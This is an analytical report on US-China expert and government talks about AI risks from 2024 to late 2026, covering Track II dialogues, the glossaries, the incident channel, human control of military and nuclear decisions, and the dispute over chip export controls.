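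Sun and Xiao, colleagues on the same team, both called for "red lines" but meant different things. Sun meant military uses of AI that are off limits. Xiao meant areas too sensitive for the two countries to cooperate in, which she said governments should define clearly and then stop expanding. She probably had Washington in mind, since she also complains about American export controls in her essay. Their different uses of the phrase are a fair argument for having a glossary.

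The delegations disagree mainly about what has to come first. Xiao wrote that "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward", and Sun thought technical agreements would remain fragile without political trust. Kahl looked for steps worth taking even between rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with arms control. If Beijing shares Xiao's view, most of Kahl's list will have to wait until relations improve, even though the dangers he wants to reduce are greatest when relations are bad.

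In the June 2026 essays by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University came closer to Kahl. He proposed a deliberately narrow channel for establishing whether an AI-related anomaly is real, whether it is spreading, and whether somebody has faked it. The two sides would exchange a short form giving the time, the sector affected, how confident they were about who was responsible, any signs of spoofing, and what they had done to contain the problem. They would leave blame for later. This is more practical than most earlier proposals because officials could fill in the form without revealing how their weapons work.

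Qi wanted the two countries' security talks to give military AI the same standing as nuclear weapons. Sun, writing in the same collection, advised against "rushing into substantive military dialogues". Sun preferred to persuade Britain, France and Russia to accept human control of nuclear weapons, and to discuss extending the principle to other strategic weapons.

### Do such talks influence governments?

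On the Brookings podcast in July 2026, Edelman defended Track II on the grounds that it offers deniability and time, but he was modest about its results. He said it can never claim better access than official diplomacy, but he hoped it contributed better ideas. Hass added that progress is "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before a sudden advance. He may well be right, but that makes it hard to tell a dialogue that is laying groundwork from one that is failing.

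Others have claimed that the talks had more influence. Kahl told the webinar that participants in the dialogue had come to agree on human control of nuclear launches, and that he was proud the two presidents had endorsed it in November 2024. Forrest credited the glossary. Qi wrote that Track II talks had had "tangible policy impact" but gave no example. A participant in a separate series, which met in Thailand in May 2024, suggested to DefenseScoop (2024) that the leaders' 2023 summit would probably not have produced results on AI without such talks.

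The dates are compatible with Kahl's account. He and Hass published the experts' understanding on nuclear weapons seven months before the leaders' statement, which New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported was the first time China had taken that position. But the American government didn't need the experts to suggest the principle, because it had already included it in an early version of its 2023 declaration on military AI. If the dialogue changed anyone's mind, it was probably in Beijing, and how Beijing made its decision is not public. Forrest's version is less likely, since the American glossary has no entry on nuclear launch decisions.

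There is much better evidence that the Chinese team has access to officials. China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and finance commission research from CISS. In June 2026 a CISS delegation went to Geneva and met the Brookings team between rounds. CISS (2026) reported that China's ambassador for disarmament briefed the delegation on the country's positions. In the same week, Xiao spoke about basic terms at UN consultations on military AI, so the subject of the glossaries reached a meeting of governments.

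The same report also supports the objection that Chinese experts may not speak independently. Xiao's talk at the UN set out "China's understanding" of the terms, based on official policy. An American who hears that in a private session learns something useful about Beijing's position, but it is weak evidence that the experts have persuaded anybody, because they may be repeating the government's ideas. The American team is not wholly private either. Jackie Kerr, the American who helped run the Bali session on terminology, worked at the Pentagon's National Defense University.

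Less than two weeks before the Bali round, Sun himself raised a different objection. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) complained that most participants in Track II talks on AI were foreign policy and military people, with few scientists or company representatives. They thought technical experts would be better at finding practical solutions and less likely to turn every problem into a geopolitical one. The main speakers in Bali included Michael Sellitto of the American AI company Anthropic, according to CISS (2024), but he was its head of geopolitics and security, and the Chinese speaker on the prospects of AI companies was a scholar from a research institute.

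CISS has since hosted a researcher from the Chinese technology company Alibaba on its podcast to discuss what industry could contribute (*Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust*, 2026). Kahl's proposed exchange of testing procedures would certainly need people who have tested these systems, but they could also reveal the most. Guest and Williams warned that talks on advanced AI could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or reveal what a country's systems can do. Testers are much more likely than retired diplomats to do either by accident.

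## What have the two governments taken up since 2024?

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, a month after Hass and Kahl's commentary appeared. They did not hold another session on AI for more than two years. Since the spring of 2026, they have agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to the Americans, the two presidents have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

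### Geneva and the two years after it

Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the Biden administration's team of technical experts in Geneva, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting focused on military uses of AI but veered into politics and trade. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that the Americans had wanted to discuss the most extreme risks from AI in detail, while the Chinese delegates wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Both accounts are American, and a Chinese delegate might describe the meeting differently.

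The American technicians could not compare methods for testing AI models with the Chinese diplomats, who did not test models themselves. The technicians presumably had no power to relax the rules on chips.

On the Brookings podcast in July 2026, Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve. He thought they should agree on both before meeting again.

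The mismatch probably explains much, but not all, of the long gap that followed. Xiao and Zhu had predicted that mistrust and the American election would hold the talks back. Trump then returned to office. A contributor to DigiChina's Stanford-based forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* recalls "dizzying" confrontations between the two governments in the spring of 2025.

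The one result from this period came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each government already thought the policy wise, so the diplomats had only to negotiate when and where to announce it. The statement is therefore a poor guide to how the two governments would handle a rule that one of them disliked.

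### How the talks resumed

MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave access to a group of organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The group included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

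The risk of AI-aided attacks on essential services, which Hass and Kahl had worried about, was now an immediate problem for both governments. The US Treasury was working with the country's 11 largest banks to patch their systems, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This may help explain why Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, rather than a diplomat or defence official, became the main American voice on AI talks with China.

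Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not yet formally announced anything, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

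Bessent also told CNBC that he did not think the discussions would be happening if China were leading the AI race. He intended to put American best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted China to listen more than to negotiate.

Arranging the talks took the whole summer. In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American delegation in September and that China had not yet decided which ministry would be responsible. MacCarthy and Schonander had heard a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body. Instead, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead on trade, in New York the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington.

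At the session, the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Treasury secretary explained that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". A few days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

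Hass and Kahl had put military AI first, but the officials who restarted the conversation were responsible for tariffs and did not command ships or drones. Soldiers and intelligence officers may have advised them, though neither government has said so.

### The Washington agreement and the incident channel

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It said the dialogue would next meet by November. Xinhua confirmed both decisions in *Urgent* (2026) and said the next round would be in November.

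The two accounts use different names for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence. The difference is harmless in a press release, but it would matter more in the rules for the channel if one side took "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models and the other took it to mean AI in general.

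Bessent has proposed a channel through which either side could promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

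That arrangement would work best for an American model that runs on its developer's servers. If the model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, the developer might notice and tell Washington, and an official there would then warn Beijing. But most Chinese models are open, meaning that anybody can download them and run them out of the developer's sight. If a criminal gang used one to shut down a hospital network in Ohio, Beijing would probably learn of it from the Americans. They would then be using a channel designed for warnings to ask a question or make an accusation.

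It also isn't clear how the channel would fit with the two armed forces' own communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments had separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The two militaries would presumably use those to discuss a misfiring patrol boat, though the people answering would need to understand the boat's software.

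### Shenzhen and the round due in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the presidents' next meeting to advance the dialogue.

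Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later spoke of a "major military operation", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

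These phrases describe different promises. A rule requiring humans to take part in any military decision would cover a ship's automatic gun, but a rule about major operations would not. The narrower rule would not have covered the imaginary patrol boat in the Taiwan Strait either, since a single shot is not a major operation. "Involved" is also vague, and might cover an officer who only launches a radar-hunting drone.

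The Chinese account is much less detailed. In the Xinhua report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report does not mention weapons or military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's view rather than an agreement between the two leaders. It does list an agreement to draw up an action plan for stable relations, so the omission of one on AI is unlikely to be a matter of style. Xi may have agreed privately and Beijing preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have described two compatible statements as an agreement. Until the governments release a shared text, Bessent's version is best read as an American description of a private conversation.

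It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be, and the spokeswoman referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November. Neither Xinhua's report on Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's on Bessent's interview mentions a round. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the announcement of a public discussion on 23 November, says the countries "are moving forward" but gives no date for a meeting. The governments may have met privately, counted the conversation in Shenzhen as the round, or missed their deadline. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, which gives officials another occasion to announce something.

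### What became of each subject

Measured by what the two governments have said in public, the subjects in the April 2024 paper have fared very unevenly.

| Subject in the paper | Status in early December 2026 | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | Agreed | Biden and Xi affirmed it in November 2024, without a formal agreement |
| Human oversight of other AI-enabled weapons | Agreed, according to Bessent | The Chinese account mentions only human control of AI in general |
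| The law of war | No public sign of discussion | |
| Unintended military escalation | Partly taken up | An incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications, but no rules for encounters |
| AI-aided attacks on infrastructure | Discussed in general terms | Misuse by non-state actors was a stated reason for the talks; no specific commitment |
| AI help with pathogens | Not named | Talks on non-state actors or on testing models could cover it |
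| Synthetic media in politics | Ignored | No public mention of deepfakes, labelling or limits on states |

Discussion of pathogens may be further along than the table suggests. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that Chinese contacts had told the American experts they were concerned about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, but he doubted that Trump and Xi could discuss something so sensitive. There is no similar sign of progress on synthetic media. Mythos had turned both governments' attention to what a model can do to a computer network, and identifying who made a false video probably seemed less urgent.

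### The dispute over official talks

Hass's fear that official talks would turn into an exchange of complaints more or less came true in Geneva. The Carnegie analysts consider scepticism about official talks appropriate and note that some former American officials share it. The usual reply is that bad preparation caused the failure. MacCarthy and Schonander want Washington to send officials of the same rank as Beijing's, along with technical experts. Hass wants diplomats to agree on the agenda first.

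Better preparation would help, but it wouldn't remove Beijing's grievance over US chip controls, which it considers the main subject. Beijing wants access to advanced chips and room to develop its AI industry, while Washington wants to talk about security. The obvious bargain would be for the United States to ease its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. The Carnegie analysts argue that Washington should reject such a deal, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep the two subjects separate, as would Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official they quote. McGuire favours tighter controls but does not think they rule out cooperation on safety.

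For Beijing, this separation means that Washington excludes the subject China cares about most, then asks for help with its own concerns. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met. The talks went ahead anyway, which lends some support to McGuire's view. But Xi may have overlooked the restrictions because he wanted progress on trade, and that patience might not last.

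Access to American models is a newer complaint. Chinese institutions could use a model like Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. But attackers could use the same abilities to find flaws, and the industry analyst Paul Triolo calls giving China access "politically radioactive" in Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that and would leave access off the agenda. They also advise Washington not to press China to restrict its open models, because Beijing would see this as an indirect way to hold back its industry, and because the United States encourages open models itself.

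Proposals differ on how much the talks should try to achieve. McGuire wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and would place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both are asking for too much. They propose regular meetings where specialists compare how they test models and reduce risks. Neither side would give anything up in return for the other's action. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this kind of cooperation "parallel".

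The main advantage of this approach is that it requires little trust. If an American tester finds a better way to check whether a model will help someone build a weapon, the method is useful whether or not China adopts it, so no inspector has to confirm anything. The approach suits the risks of criminal cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, where each government would want safeguards even if the other had none.

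It is much less suited to military AI. A navy that makes its drones wait for human permission may lose a fight against one that does not, so it has reason to negotiate for the same restraint in return. Kahl's proposed rule for routine encounters would require such a negotiation, as would any serious version of what Bessent described after Shenzhen.

The two governments have already gone slightly further than the modest model. In July MacCarthy and Schonander went no further than suggesting "perhaps" a commitment to make contact about urgent developments between meetings, and by the end of September the presidents had agreed to create a channel for this. But the governments have published none of the red lines that Triolo wanted to accompany the channel. Trump's position makes them unlikely for now. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve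 America's lead, and in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

The case for talking despite mutual distrust is that the two countries share dangers. Edelman described the unofficial dialogue as a matter "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", and compared it with the talks that Washington and Moscow held during the Cold War. Bessent made a similar point after Shenzhen, saying that keeping a human involved in major operations had nothing to do with competition.

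In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, the translation of an article for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, Xiao (2026) called sustained dialogue a strategic necessity from the Chinese side because the risks of the most advanced models cross borders. Xiao argued that dialogue could help the two countries manage common risks, build confidence on technical matters and keep competition from turning into a crisis, but did not expect it to end the rivalry. Xiao asked for less here than in an essay of November 2025, which put mutual trust first.

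Xiao's evidence that the two countries are drawing closer on safety comes largely from the heads of AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the leaders of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai have all spoken publicly about preparing for AI that matches human abilities. Their agreement would help specialists who want to compare tests, but it has less bearing on weapons, because none of these executives decides what a military lets machines do.
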